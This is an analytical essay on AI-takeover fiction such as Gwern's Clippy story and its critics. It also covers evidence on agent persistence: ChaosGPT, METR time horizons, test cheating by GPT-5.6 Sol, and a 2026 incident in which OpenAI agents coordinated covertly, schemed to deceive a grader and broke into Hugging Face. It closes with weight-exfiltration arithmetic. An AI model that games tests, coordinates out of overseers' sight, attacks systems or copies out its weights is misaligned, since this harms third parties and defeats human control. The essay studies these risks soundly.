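The site's users judged the story again in an annual review of older posts. In December 2023, *The LessWrong 2022 Review* (RobertM, 2023) listed it tenth by vote total among 339 nominated posts. In the final vote in January 2024, it came seventh among the 161 posts with a positive score, according to *Voting Results for the 2022 Review*, which numbers posts from zero. Cotra's argument came tenth and Veedrac's story 23rd. LessWrong users had published 5,330 posts in 2022, so all three did very well.

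But *Vote in the LessWrong Review* describes the vote as a signal of which posts mattered most, with options running from "good" (1 point) through "important" (4) to "extremely important" (9). The post in fifth place, "Reward is not the optimization target", argues that reinforcement learning does not generally produce a system that pursues reward for its own sake, which is how HQU becomes dangerous. Voters put both posts near the top, which makes much more sense if they were rewarding influence than if they were endorsing the mechanism. A later commenter, apparently writing for the review, called the story very influential and one of the best of its era, but conceded that there were clear criticisms.

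On Hacker News, people often used the story as a starting point for other subjects. One long discussion covered capitalism, the Borg from *Star Trek* and why chimpanzees are bad at throwing, so a high comment count there doesn't mean many people were judging the plot. In early 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot was in the news for behaving strangely, another reader thought events were starting to resemble Gwern's story. The reader's reasoning was that the internet was filling with arguments about whether chatbots are agents, and a model trained on those arguments might apply the idea to itself.

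In the same discussion, somebody asked Gwern whether, without a new engineering breakthrough, a model could start to represent itself as an agent in a world. A reply that appears to be his called this "a small possibility" and stressed that nobody could predict when a larger model would gain a new ability. If the reply is his, Gwern gave a central step of his plot only a small chance. Recommendations elsewhere, such as *Clippy²*, are evidence that people shared the story, but not that they thought it would happen.

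### Could anyone build HQU?

The most detailed technical criticism came from the LessWrong commenter who could not work out how HQU's loops fit together. Gwern describes a search that outputs programs, which he calls "binary blobs", and also something that remembers a long history of varied tasks. The commenter asked what the part that produces blobs would have left to do if one blob went through all the tasks and remembered them.

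The commenter also questioned the training method. Gwern's researcher can finish the job overnight because the "critical batch size" is huge. This is the number of examples per training step beyond which adding more hardly speeds up learning. Researchers had measured it for gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network's weights a little at a time to reduce its errors, but HQU comes out of an evolutionary search, which works differently. The commenter allowed that evolution might have a similar limit on useful population size, but couldn't see why the story needed to assume one. The commenter also found it odd that future researchers would rely on the "stupidest" method of optimisation, when progress up to 2022 had come from finding ways to use gradient descent on more and more problems.

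The current text resolves part of this, since evolution is only the outer process and the programs it finds reinvent gradient descent. It is harder to settle the commenter's question of whether anything from the chapter "1 Day" onward would fail to happen in an enormous GPT or MuZero (DeepMind's game-playing system). If it would all still happen, the exotic design doesn't matter and the reader can ignore it. Otherwise, Gwern is making an interesting claim about what the popular methods can't do, and he should have stated it.

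At least one later event does need the exotic design. HQU can carry the Clippy idea from one task to another only through continual learning, which a GPT in ordinary use doesn't have. Gwern's narrator treats continual learning as an advance that came after the "old-fashioned 2020s era research paradigm", which fits badly with the promise in *It Looks Like You’re Trying To Take Over The World* to use "solely known sorts" of network. Each ingredient had some research behind it in 2022, but nobody had combined them, and catastrophic forgetting was still an unsolved problem. This is the sceptics' best technical point, because it concerns the one claim meant to set the story apart from ordinary science fiction.

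The commenter complained that readers who took the references seriously, as essential parts of a structure, could not make out that structure. The commenter did not accuse Gwern of dropping names for effect.

### Do the links support the plot?

A harsher reader called the links a "Gish gallop". The phrase comes from Duane Gish, a creationist known for raising more points in a timed debate than his opponent could answer. Applied to Gwern's story, it means that dozens of citations make the plot look well supported because hardly anyone will check them.

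Another commenter thought "Gish gallop" was the wrong label. The arguments in a Gish gallop are independent, and when an opponent refutes one, the speaker moves to the next. Gwern presents one chain of events with a citation for each link. The commenter argued that if readers treat this as a trick, nobody can ever make a complicated argument with support for its steps. This is a fair defence of Gwern's honesty, but it holds him to a higher standard, because every link in a chain must hold, whereas one sound argument out of twenty independent ones can be enough.

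So it matters whether the links support the story's claims, and readers examined one closely. Gwern mentions "learning implicit tree search à la MuZero" among HQU's training tasks. Tree search is explicit when programmers have written the procedure for it. In implicit search, the network would have learned to do something equivalent inside its own layers, without such a procedure. A commenter called LGS objected that the link led to the MuZero paper, and that MuZero's search is explicit because its designers built it in.

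A machine learning writer known as nostalgebraist disagreed and explained how the training works:

1. The network suggests promising moves.
2. The built-in search uses those suggestions to look ahead, and arrives at a better choice than the network made unaided.
3. Training adjusts the network so that next time its first suggestion is closer to the choice the search arrived at.

The network is therefore learning to predict the result of a search. It might do this by searching internally or by learning to evaluate positions very well, and the design doesn't rule out either. LGS replied that this only shows what MuZero *attempts* to learn, and asked for evidence that it succeeds. LGS said it would be convincing if the network could beat people at Go with the explicit search switched off.

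LGS was right about the citation, because a paper that leaves a possibility open doesn't establish it. The link apparently now leads to the *‘MuZero’ directory* on Gwern's site, a long list of research that includes papers on networks that learn part of the search themselves, such as TreeQN and MCTSnets. Those papers are more relevant than the original one, but readers have to find them among dozens of others, so the new link is unlikely to satisfy anyone who already suspected a Gish gallop.

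The claim has held up better than the source cited for it. In "Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" (2024), Erik Jenner and colleagues examined the network inside the chess program Leela with its search turned off. They found that in some positions the network represented its own best move two turns later, and that interfering with this representation made its choice of move worse. This is some implicit look-ahead, but well short of a general ability to plan. The plot doesn't require implicit look-ahead, because HQU's escape doesn't depend on looking far ahead and Clippy later rents enough computers to search explicitly.

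One good check of a single link doesn't show whether the others are sound. Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, said he would have welcomed a critic who opened the first three references, explained what was wrong with each, and concluded that the rest were probably flawed too. Nobody in the thread did this systematically, so both the admirers who found every link impressive and the reader who called the links a gallop claimed more than they had checked.

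Gwern asked readers whether he should present the story twice, first without links and then with them. He wanted them to dismiss the technical language as made up on the first reading and discover on the second how much of it referred to real research. He admitted that he might be greatly overestimating how many people would read it twice, and another user guessed that ten would skim it for every one who did. Gwern eventually built a "reader mode" that hides the links until the reader reaches the end of the page. This makes the story more pleasant to read, but most people now read the whole plot before they see any of the evidence for it.

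### Ten percent or one percent

The Gish gallop charge also started an argument about the word "plausible". Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied "Plausible" and asked whether any of the linked articles failed to support the story. Bensinger was astonished that anyone could find it plausible that Gwern was trying to deceive people. Bensinger used the word for things that were at least about 10% likely, and in this context he had taken Habryka to mean 50% or more. Habryka put the hypothesis at around 1%. He used "plausible" to mean only that an idea was fine to think about, and he knew of no word for a lower probability.

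Other users then described how they used the words, and they disagreed too. Several thought "possible" sounded more likely than "plausible", and several thought the opposite. One said "plausible" could mean either that an idea is less likely than the leading explanation but worth keeping in mind, or that the speaker hasn't noticed an obvious contradiction and hasn't looked very hard for one. Bensinger added that his threshold for calling something plausible depended on the alternatives. He would call it plausible that he'll draw number 23 from an urn of a hundred numbered balls, since no other number is more likely. If the urn instead held 33 balls in each of three colours and one black ball, he wouldn't normally call drawing the black ball plausible, although the chance is also 1%.

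These people were discussing Gwern's motives, but readers also used the word "plausible" about his plot. A Hacker News commenter, for example, said that the story illustrates a plausible scenario that many people had not yet understood. Suppose two readers both think there is a 3% chance of something like it happening. A reader who uses the word as Bensinger does would call it implausible, and one who uses it as Habryka does would call it plausible, even though they agree about the probability. A reader using Habryka's meaning may not have a probability in mind.

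Readers who called the story plausible also often didn't make clear which claim they meant. They may have meant that a model could exploit a badly written website, that some AI will one day escape, or that these particular events will happen in this order. The third claim is far stronger than the other two. Many readers found the Clippy story plausible, but we can learn almost nothing from that, because hardly any of them gave a probability and said which claim it was for.

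### The flaw in the cryptocurrency

An anonymous commenter who works on zero-knowledge proofs criticized the way Clippy gets its money. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing the underlying information. A private currency can use one to show that a payment creates no new coins while keeping the amounts secret. In the story, the currency's proofs use floating-point numbers, the usual computer format for decimals, which rounds off results that don't fit. Clippy finds an error in these calculations and uses it to create coins that nobody can detect.

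The specialist objected that nobody builds such a system. Practical proofs work on whole numbers, and imitating floating-point arithmetic with them takes an enormous number of extra steps. A proof that normally takes about a second and fills tens of kilobytes might then take minutes or hours and fill megabytes. The specialist therefore considered the idea "totally impractical".

Gwern replied that he knew the currency's use of floating-point numbers was a bad idea and had chosen it on purpose. He argued that cryptocurrencies regularly lose fortunes to mistakes no competent engineer would have expected. One with a market value in the billions had abandoned binary arithmetic for ternary, which uses three digits instead of two, so he thought an obscure newcomer could plausibly misuse floating-point numbers. He thought a real flaw would probably be more embarrassing than his invented one. He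 also suggested that somebody might deliberately choose an inefficient design to hide a weakness. The current text of the story includes this explanation, and Clippy later learns that the currency's designers had planned to rob their own customers. It isn't clear whether Gwern added this after the argument.

The specialist had the better case on the engineering. A general record of carelessness makes some absurd flaw likely, but it does little to make this one plausible, because a currency that takes an hour to prove each payment would struggle to attract several billion dollars. The objection hardly affects the plot. Clippy needs money from a weak currency, and the specialist listed several more realistic ways to get it, including exploiting a weakness that affected the currency Monero in 2017, so Gwern could replace one sentence and keep everything that follows.

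The specialist's main argument, however, was about trust. Most readers can't judge Gwern's claims about neural networks, but they can judge claims in their own field, and if those are careless, they have reason to doubt the rest. This is a sensible method, and few readers have a better one. It works best when the mistakes come from a general lack of care, and less well when the author has changed a detail for a joke, as Gwern says he did here. It also requires the checker to be right. The specialist had cited Gwern's use of a slang word as further evidence of ignorance, but several dictionaries supported Gwern's usage. The specialist's remaining objection, that Clippy would run far too slowly on scattered rented machines, is a separate technical question. The two became hostile and stopped without agreeing.

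### Power stations and factories

Other readers were willing to assume that Clippy could take over the whole internet, but asked what it would do next, since making a new product requires a factory, and building one takes physical labour. One commenter could imagine a patient AI that used its stolen money to order specialised equipment and waited a month for delivery. But Gwern's Clippy acts openly within days, which creates a serious risk that people will panic and turn everything off.

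A commenter called PoignardAzur developed this further, arguing that operators could shut down the main internet exchanges and data centres within minutes, though this would do terrible damage. If people started dying, the power stations would soon stop, because they depend on mines, pipelines, lorries and the people who run them. Clippy could not build enough robots in a few days to replace these workers, and the robots would also need electricity.

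Gwern answered that the critics kept forgetting the story's nuclear war and epidemics, which leave people unable to organise a shutdown. He also doubted that a shutdown would be easy, because Russia had spent years preparing to cut off parts of the internet and still had not managed it in Ukraine, where the army could also use satellites. He added that computers alone need much less electricity than computers and human civilisation together, so Clippy could get by on the remaining electricity and have plenty of time to solve its other problems.

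PoignardAzur accepted that Clippy could kill everyone, given the story's assumptions, but doubted whether it would outlast its victims. PoignardAzur argued that Russia had not tried everything a desperate world might try, and that it didn't control the cities where the data centres were. After the last person died, Clippy would have to rebuild mining, refining, power generation and the manufacture of spare parts from rubble, using only the robots it had built beforehand. Any missing part could stop the whole effort, and a solar storm in those first months could destroy Clippy.

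Gwern's reply holds for the danger to people, as acknowledged in the rejoinder, because humanity would still be dead even if the machine died a year later. The rejoinder is a stronger objection to the plot. Clippy's goal is to keep its reward going for as long as possible, and killing the people who run the power stations puts that at risk. A system as good at planning as Gwern describes should wait until it has replacements for them. In the story, a successor makes tiny self-copying machines, which would solve the supply problem. But Gwern's promise to use only known methods covers neural networks, not manufacturing, and nobody has invented such machines. Without them, what takes Clippy days would probably take years, giving people much more time to notice and respond. One commenter who shared the doubt about factories expected a delay of only "a couple of months or years".

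### What a detailed story can prove

The zero-knowledge specialist hoped that nobody would "generalize from fictional evidence". The phrase comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2007 essay "The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence", which criticises people who begin a discussion of AI with *The Terminator* or *The Matrix* as if the films had reported real events. An author chooses what happens in a story, so a bad ending in fiction doesn't make bad endings more common in reality. Gwern agreed that fiction is "just entertaining lies". He hoped readers would learn from the linked research and think about it more flexibly.

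A story can still serve as a counterexample. If a sceptic claims that an AI takeover would require somebody to program the AI with a hostile goal, a writer can answer by describing a takeover in which nobody does. The story refutes the claim only if every step could really happen, and even then it doesn't show that such a takeover is likely. The difference between showing that a takeover is possible and showing that it is likely helps explain several of the disputes about Clippy. Defenders were treating the story as a counterexample to claims that AI must stay safe, while critics were treating it as a forecast.

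Readers find it hard to separate how convincing a story is from how probable it is, because added detail makes it more convincing but less probable. In the 1983 paper that gave the conjunction fallacy its name, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described asking one group of professional forecasters for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group for the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would suspend relations. The second event can't be more likely than the first, because it includes the first. Yet the average estimate was 0.47% for the second event and 0.14% for the first. The invasion gave people a reason for the break in relations, which made it easier to picture.

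Gwern's story has hundreds of such details. A small example with invented numbers shows how much they matter. Divide the plot into four stages: a model acquires a dangerous aim, gets out, obtains money and computers, and overcomes human resistance. Suppose each stage has a 50% chance of happening *somehow*, given the ones before it, but only a 1% chance of happening in exactly the way Gwern describes. Then

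*P(all four stages, somehow) = 0.5⁴ ≈ 6%*,

*P(all four stages, as written) = 0.01⁴ = 1 in 100 million*.

If the specialist proved that no currency could have the flaw in the story, the second probability would drop to zero. The first would hardly change, because the chance of the third stage would fall only from 50% to 49%, and the total from 6.25% to about 6.1%. If the problem of power stations and factories instead halved the chance of the last stage, the first probability would fall to about 3%. That objection is more serious because it applies to every takeover in which machines have to manage without people, however they obtained their money.

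The word "somehow" also makes the story too easy to defend. When a critic refutes one route, a defender can always say there must be others, but a 50% chance of unspecified others is a guess until somebody describes a few and checks them. Detail doesn't make one ending more likely than another, either. A LessWrong reader asked whether anyone could imagine, just as concretely, a takeoff that begins in a great power's cyber-warfare programme and still produces a friendly AI. A writer with Gwern's knowledge and patience could probably do it, with links to real papers at every step.

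## Does a loop give a language model lasting goals?

The stories differ on where a dangerous goal comes from. In Veedrac's story, a script writes the goal into every request to a model that has none of its own. In the stories by Gwern, Barnett and Simeon, training puts the goal into the weights. Fiction can't settle which is right, however detailed it is, but developers have since run a great many language models in loops, so there is now some evidence from real systems.

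The program that frees disk space illustrates the dispute. Suppose its thirtieth command fails because it lacks permission to delete a folder. If the system has a lasting goal, it tries another folder, or makes a note and comes back later. It keeps freeing space even after the context window fills up and the scaffold replaces the early text with a summary. Without a lasting goal, it may repeat the failed command ten more times, start writing an essay on file permissions, or output DONE while the disk is still full.

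A language model run in a loop needs a goal, which a one-line prompt can supply, and persistence, which is harder to get. People who think a loop is enough expect the model to persist if it predicts well and keeps good notes. Their opponents expect it to persist only if training rewarded persistence, and they also expect a trained model to have habits that nobody put in the prompt.

| Test | Expected result if the loop is enough | Expected result if training must supply the goal |
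|---|---|---|
| The same loop around a plain text predictor | It works on the goal as long as the notes mention it | It drifts, repeats itself or stops early |
| A better scaffold around the same model | Much longer tasks become possible | Little changes |
| A new goal in the prompt | The old goal disappears | Habits from training carry over |
| An impossible task | The system gives up or carries on, depending on the prompt | The system does whatever training rewarded |

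### Authors and characters

In September 2022 the pseudonymous writer janus published the essay "Simulators". Scott Alexander explains in *Janus Simulators* that writers on AI risk had spent the 2010s arguing over which of several imagined designs would be safest, and that janus argued a language model like GPT was none of them.

Janus compares the model to the laws of physics. The same laws govern a falling rock and a woman running for a train, and they have no goal even though the woman does. In the same way, a language model can continue a text about a schemer and then a weather report. Janus calls the model a simulator and the things in its text simulacra. A character can be an agent although the model has no aim, and the next prompt can replace that character with a different one. Alexander warned readers not to picture ChatGPT here, because he thought it was no more advanced than earlier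 models and their strangeness was just harder to see in it.

The essay's distinction shows that a loop could contain an agent even if the network inside it isn't one. It doesn't show how long a character can last. Talk of simulacra also doesn't explain how a language model works, which irritated one critic.

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, made a similar argument in December that is easier to test. People write documents for a purpose, but a model in training receives only the documents and no direct evidence of what the writers had in mind. Andreas argued that the model nevertheless learns to infer what kind of writer probably produced a text, including the writer's beliefs and goals, and uses this to predict what comes next. One way to write the idea is

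*P(next word | text) = Σ P(author | text) × P(next word | author, text)*,

where the sum runs over all the authors who might have written the text. A real network needn't calculate the sum explicitly. Andreas surveyed experiments in which models did infer and use such properties, called the models of the day error-prone, and thought they could still become building blocks for systems that act intentionally.

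If a predictor works this way, a goal in a loop lasts as long as the text points to an author who has that goal, so it makes sense to repeat the goal in every request, as Veedrac's script does. But the text in a loop also records everything that went wrong. Twenty failed commands in a row point to an incompetent author, as the flawed opening lines do in Gwern's example. A pure predictor should therefore tend to get worse after mistakes, which is when an agent most needs to recover.

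### Auto-GPT and ChaosGPT

In spring 2023 hobbyists began using Auto-GPT, a free scaffold that sent a model's output back to the model until it had finished a job. Its makers said it "chains together LLM 'thoughts'" to pursue whatever goal the user sets, according to IFLScience's *An AI program is currently trying to destroy humanity*. Auto-GPT broke the goal into smaller steps and displayed the model's reasoning as it worked.

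On 5 April a user posted a video of a modified copy named ChaosGPT. According to The Quint, the user gave it five goals: destroy humanity, establish global dominance, cause chaos and destruction, control humanity through manipulation, and attain immortality. The user also switched on "continuous mode", despite a warning that the program might "run forever or carry out actions you would not usually authorize". According to Know Your Meme, ChaosGPT researched nuclear weapons, tried and failed to recruit other AI tools, and sent tweets. The video got more than 119,000 views, but ChaosGPT did no harm.

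The loop did give the model a direction. Looking up weapons, seeking allies and addressing the public are reasonable first moves for a villain, and they are also what a story about a villain would contain. janus and Andreas would lead us to expect this. It is much harder to learn about persistence from the experiment, because a system this weak would have failed however long it kept trying. The model also wasn't a pure predictor. According to The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI*, it was GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had already trained to follow instructions.

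In a thread called *ChaosGPT* on OpenAI's forum, one user predicted that people who automate work they don't understand would suffer "a complete loss of control". The user meant a ruined project rather than a takeover, and argued that skilled work requires a structured understanding of the process. Commenters on Simeon's takeover story also mentioned ChaosGPT. One of them worried more about careless users than about the model, and ChaosGPT supports that worry. It also supports the reader who had told Veedrac that somebody would run the paperclip script, since a user ran ChaosGPT, which had a far worse goal, as soon as the software allowed it.

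### How long a task can agents complete?

METR, a research group in Berkeley, California, publishes the best-known measurements of what agents can do without help. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the method. The researchers timed skilled people on a set of software tasks, gave AI agents the same tasks, and fitted a curve to the agents' results. If a task takes a person time *t*, the curve puts the agent's chance of success at

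*p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)*.

Here *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the time horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also gives the length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time, which is always shorter and is a quarter of *h* if *k* is 1. Task length is measured by how long a person takes. An agent may finish a 12-hour task much sooner than a person would, so a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that it can run for 12 hours.

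Lee (2026) lists some of the results in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. GPT-3.5 had a horizon of about 30 seconds, which is short enough to explain ChaosGPT's failure. GPT-4 reached 4 minutes, OpenAI's o1 reached 40 minutes in late 2024, and GPT-5 reached 3 hours in August 2025. In February 2026, METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown by a factor of roughly 3.3 a year. The forum post *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* used METR's revised set of tasks and estimated that the horizon had recently grown by a factor of about 10 a year.

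The newest figures are the least reliable. METR's range for Opus 4.6's time horizon is 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set and the tests therefore give little evidence of its limit. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* gives a horizon of at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but only five of METR's 228 tasks are that long.

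For GPT-5.6 Sol, from June 2026, the estimate ranges from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how one counts its cheating. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids, and detected more of it in this model than in any other public model it had run on the same scaffold. In one case the model found hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR did not consider any of these time estimates a reliable measure of the model's ability. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities of public models were still getting harder to measure.

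Ordinary work is also messier than METR's tasks, which are self-contained and easy to check. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete the company's real research tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Based on the October figures, the horizon for this work would be around two or three hours. Success also varied by type of work, with agents succeeding at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 35% of those that involved launching one.

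In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam takes such data as proof that METR's chart badly overstates what agents can do at work, and he argues that the gap is widening. He is right that a time horizon measured on tidy software tasks doesn't carry over to office work. But OpenAI's success rate on the longer tasks nearly tripled in seven months, so the messier evidence also shows agents getting better at long work.

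All these tasks specify a goal, so the measurements show how long agents can stay effective when someone has told them what to do. ChaosGPT lacked that persistence. The measurements don't show whether an agent has a goal it would keep if the prompt changed.

### Did the model improve, or the scaffold?

Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* notes that METR tested most models with the same scaffold, apart from slight changes for o1 and its preview version. If the scaffold barely changed while the time horizon grew by a large factor, most of the growth must have come from the models. In 2026 METR still ran GPT-5.6 Sol in what it calls a ReAct harness, named after the simple loop of October 2022. A loop much like the one around GPT-3.5 could support hours of work with a better model inside it.

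This counts against the idea that scaffolding was what the models lacked. It doesn't show that scaffolds are useless, because a test that keeps the scaffold fixed can't measure how much a better one would have added. It also doesn't show which change to the models mattered, because developers made the networks larger, trained them on different text and used much more reinforcement learning in the same few years.

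*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the longer horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, together with better reasoning and use of tools. A simple calculation shows why reliability has such a large effect. If every step succeeds with probability *q* and one failure ruins the task, the chance of completing *n* steps is

*qⁿ*.

An agent has an even chance of completing 69 steps at *q* = 0.99, and 693 steps at *q* = 0.999. Cutting the failure rate from 1% to 0.1% multiplies the length of a feasible task by ten, though a user who watched a single step would hardly notice the difference. An agent that can recover from failures can complete even longer tasks.

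Reinforcement learning is well suited to teaching a model to recover from mistakes. When the reward depends on the final result, training strengthens whatever the model did to rescue a task that was going wrong. Training on text alone teaches it to continue the record plausibly, even if the plausible continuation is another mistake. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* links the faster growth to spending on reinforcement learning, and predicts that growth will slow once this takes up a sizable share of the computing budget. The timing fits, but other things changed at the same time, and the post doesn't include a controlled comparison. The evidence supports the training side of the dispute on persistence, but it doesn't establish what fraction of a 12-hour horizon comes from reinforcement learning.

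### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without being instructed to. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) wrote that the agents had escaped OpenAI's control. But OpenAI did not mention in its own account that any model copied its weights to outside computers, so the agents did not escape the way Clippy does.

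Most of the evidence comes from two accounts published in August 2026. OpenAI wrote *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, and Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Cotra had also written the 2022 argument about the model called Alex. The three spent six days at OpenAI and read about 1,300 transcripts with the help of AI agents.

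In the test, ExploitGym, an agent has to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and bring back a piece of data as proof. The task is impossible for an estimated 30 to 40% of the programs because the specified weakness can't be used this way. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Some that were stuck found a way to leave messages for others in a system they all used for installing software.

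About 1,200 agents eventually used this message board, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% were copies of an unreleased research model, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

By the time of the attack, the agents had worked out how to produce the required data without doing the tasks. But they had read a description of the test online, and from then on they reasoned as if a grader would check their transcripts and reject any answer obtained in the wrong way. They therefore started large joint projects to deceive the grader. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the grader worked, and much less to steal answers. OpenAI wasn't using such a grader, so the agents could have handed in the data they had and received full marks.

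#### Which story does it resemble?

The message board closely resembles Veedrac's swarm. Separate runs shared results through stored text, divided up the work and appointed coordinators. The agent that started the board handed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget. The newcomer organised hundreds of others, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had worked on assignments that came from it directly or indirectly. Some agents with little budget left ran experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks, so that others could learn from the results. The project therefore outlasted many of the runs that worked on it, as happens in Veedrac's story when a database keeps the results of each call.

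Veedrac's swarm begins with a script that gives the model instructions for calling itself, whereas OpenAI had tried to keep these agents apart. Veedrac's model had also never been rewarded for pursuing anything over many steps. OpenAI's research model had been trained extensively with reinforcement learning, and the company traces some of the behaviour to that training. Complicated cheating and unauthorised messages between agents both became more common over a training run that contributed to the model. In one training task, an agent that was supposed to recreate a software package broke into the testing system, copied the original and earned a high reward. Simeon's model learns to rob banks by the same mechanism, with money as the reward.

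The agents' interest in the grader also recalls Gwern's HQU, which represents its reward as the output of separate software it could tamper with. Unlike HQU, though, no agent needed to identify with an evil AI from a story. HQU also pursues an ever larger reward, whereas these agents were trying to pass one test.

Simeon's sceptical reader had expected a company to watch such a model closely. OpenAI did not link its agents to the attack until 20 July, nine days after they had gained access to Hugging Face's servers. Its monitors that read models' reasoning weren't running on this test. OpenAI later found that these monitors would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in.

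#### What came from training, and what from the text?

On 6 July, while dealing with an outage, OpenAI replaced the system that held an earlier message board, which deleted its messages. The next agents in the investigators' data began running the following evening, and within about 20 hours agents had a new board. They couldn't have learned the habit from the old messages. This supports the view that the habit came from training, since a tendency that returns after the text is deleted is probably in the weights. But the agents' circumstances could also explain the new board. They had similar impossible tasks and a similar weakness to exploit, and a capable model might find the same trick each time.

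The agents' direction was much less stable. Some stopped working on their own tasks and worked for what they called the "swarm" in their reasoning. When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours, and more than 90% of them soon joined in. One agent wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, and paused. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and carried on. Others read the same board and refused to take part because the attack was unethical.

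These agents took up goals from text, much as janus and Andreas would have predicted, but they pursued those goals longer and more competently than ChaosGPT did. This suggests that most of their persistence came from training and that the surrounding text could redirect it. Such an agent's goal can change with the next message it reads, so it may be harder to predict than Barnett's model, whose love of flowers is fixed.

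The scaffold also affected how often the model tried to break into infrastructure. In a test OpenAI built afterwards, this tendency could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the scaffold and standing instructions that ChatGPT's customers get. Agents also tried riskier strategies the longer they reasoned about a task, so the same weights could be more dangerous in a longer run. If training fixes a model's goals, that alone would not explain why the scaffold and instructions change its behaviour so much.

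This reading relies heavily on OpenAI, which says only that training "may have contributed" to the behaviour. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how it arose during training. They warn that the AI agents that helped them made mistakes and often adopted the perspective of the agents in the transcripts, so the swarm may appear more reasonable or better coordinated than it was.

Later training seems to have changed the behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes another test based on the incident, which gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it attacks anything it doesn't have permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. If the figures are right, a capable model in a loop doesn't inevitably overstep. But OpenAI designed the test around a failure it already knew about, so a model that passes could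 still overstep in a situation the test doesn't cover.

### What would settle the question

The most direct test would put the same scaffold around two versions of one network: the base model, fresh from pretraining, and a version with added reinforcement learning on long tasks. Researchers would then repeat the test with a better scaffold. If *h* is the time horizon, the two effects are

*training effect = h(trained, simple loop) / h(base, simple loop)*,

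*scaffold effect = h(base, better scaffold) / h(base, simple loop)*.

The loop view predicts that changing the scaffold will have a large effect, and the training view predicts that training will. Both effects could be large, and a better scaffold might help only a trained model, so the fourth combination, the trained model in the better scaffold, is also worth testing.

The base model might fail only because it is worse at the individual steps. To rule this out, researchers could use tasks made of short steps that both versions do equally well in isolation, and vary only the number of steps. The choice of base model also matters, because recent web text includes a lot of writing about agents and some records of agents at work, so a predictor trained on it has many examples of persistence to imitate. A network trained only on text from before 2023 would be closer to the one Veedrac had in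 mind.

Measuring horizons would still reveal little about whether the goal comes from the text in the loop or from the model's training. To test this, researchers could withdraw the goal halfway through a run, remove it from the notes without comment, or set an impossible task and say that stopping is fine. If the system follows the changed text, the goal was in the text. If the trained version keeps returning to the old goal, or keeps looking for ways to satisfy a grader that nobody has mentioned, that persistence comes from training rather than the loop.

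METR has proposed a related test for real incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Researchers would remove part of the training data, retrain the model and see whether the behaviour disappears. For the July attack, they could leave out the tasks that had rewarded cheating, or those that taught agents to work together, and rerun ExploitGym. Retraining a model of that size would be very expensive, and a smaller one might not be persistent enough to misbehave in the same way. The original is also unavailable for comparison. OpenAI told Wijk and colleagues that it had deactivated and encrypted the research model, and that its own researchers could not use it.

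## Could a model copy itself out and run elsewhere?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on OpenAI's own computers, so the company could switch them off. In *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World*, MoogleBook loses that option within a day, when HQU copies itself to somebody else's machine. By the end of the weekend, Clippy is running on about a billion devices. For this to work, the weights have to leave the company's computers, and a model built for one enormous cluster has to do useful work on slower machines with poor connections.

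In the comments on *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World*, the specialist who criticised the story's cryptocurrency also called it "absurd" that Clippy could run on scattered cloud computers "within 5 orders of magnitude" of its original performance. This reader had written programs for a supercomputer and maintained software that ran on special-purpose chips. Five orders of magnitude is a factor of 100,000, so a calculation that took HQU one second would take Clippy more than a day. Gwern thought the slowdown would be closer to a factor of 5 or 10.

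### Getting 50 terabytes out

Copying time is the size of the copy divided by the speed of the connection. Fifty terabytes is 4 × 10^14 bits, which takes 4.6 days at 1 gigabit a second and 11 hours at 10. In the story, HQU has its breakthrough at three in the morning and finishes copying itself while the researcher is still asleep. If the transfer lasts from three until nine, it has to average about 18.5 gigabits a second. Some rented servers have connections that fast, so this is possible, but a very large flow of data would have to go out without triggering an alarm.

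Real models are much smaller than HQU. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, whose weights the company published in August 2025, takes up about 65 gigabytes. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published a month earlier, has a trillion parameters and takes up about a terabyte at one byte per parameter. Companies that keep their weights private rarely reveal their models' sizes.

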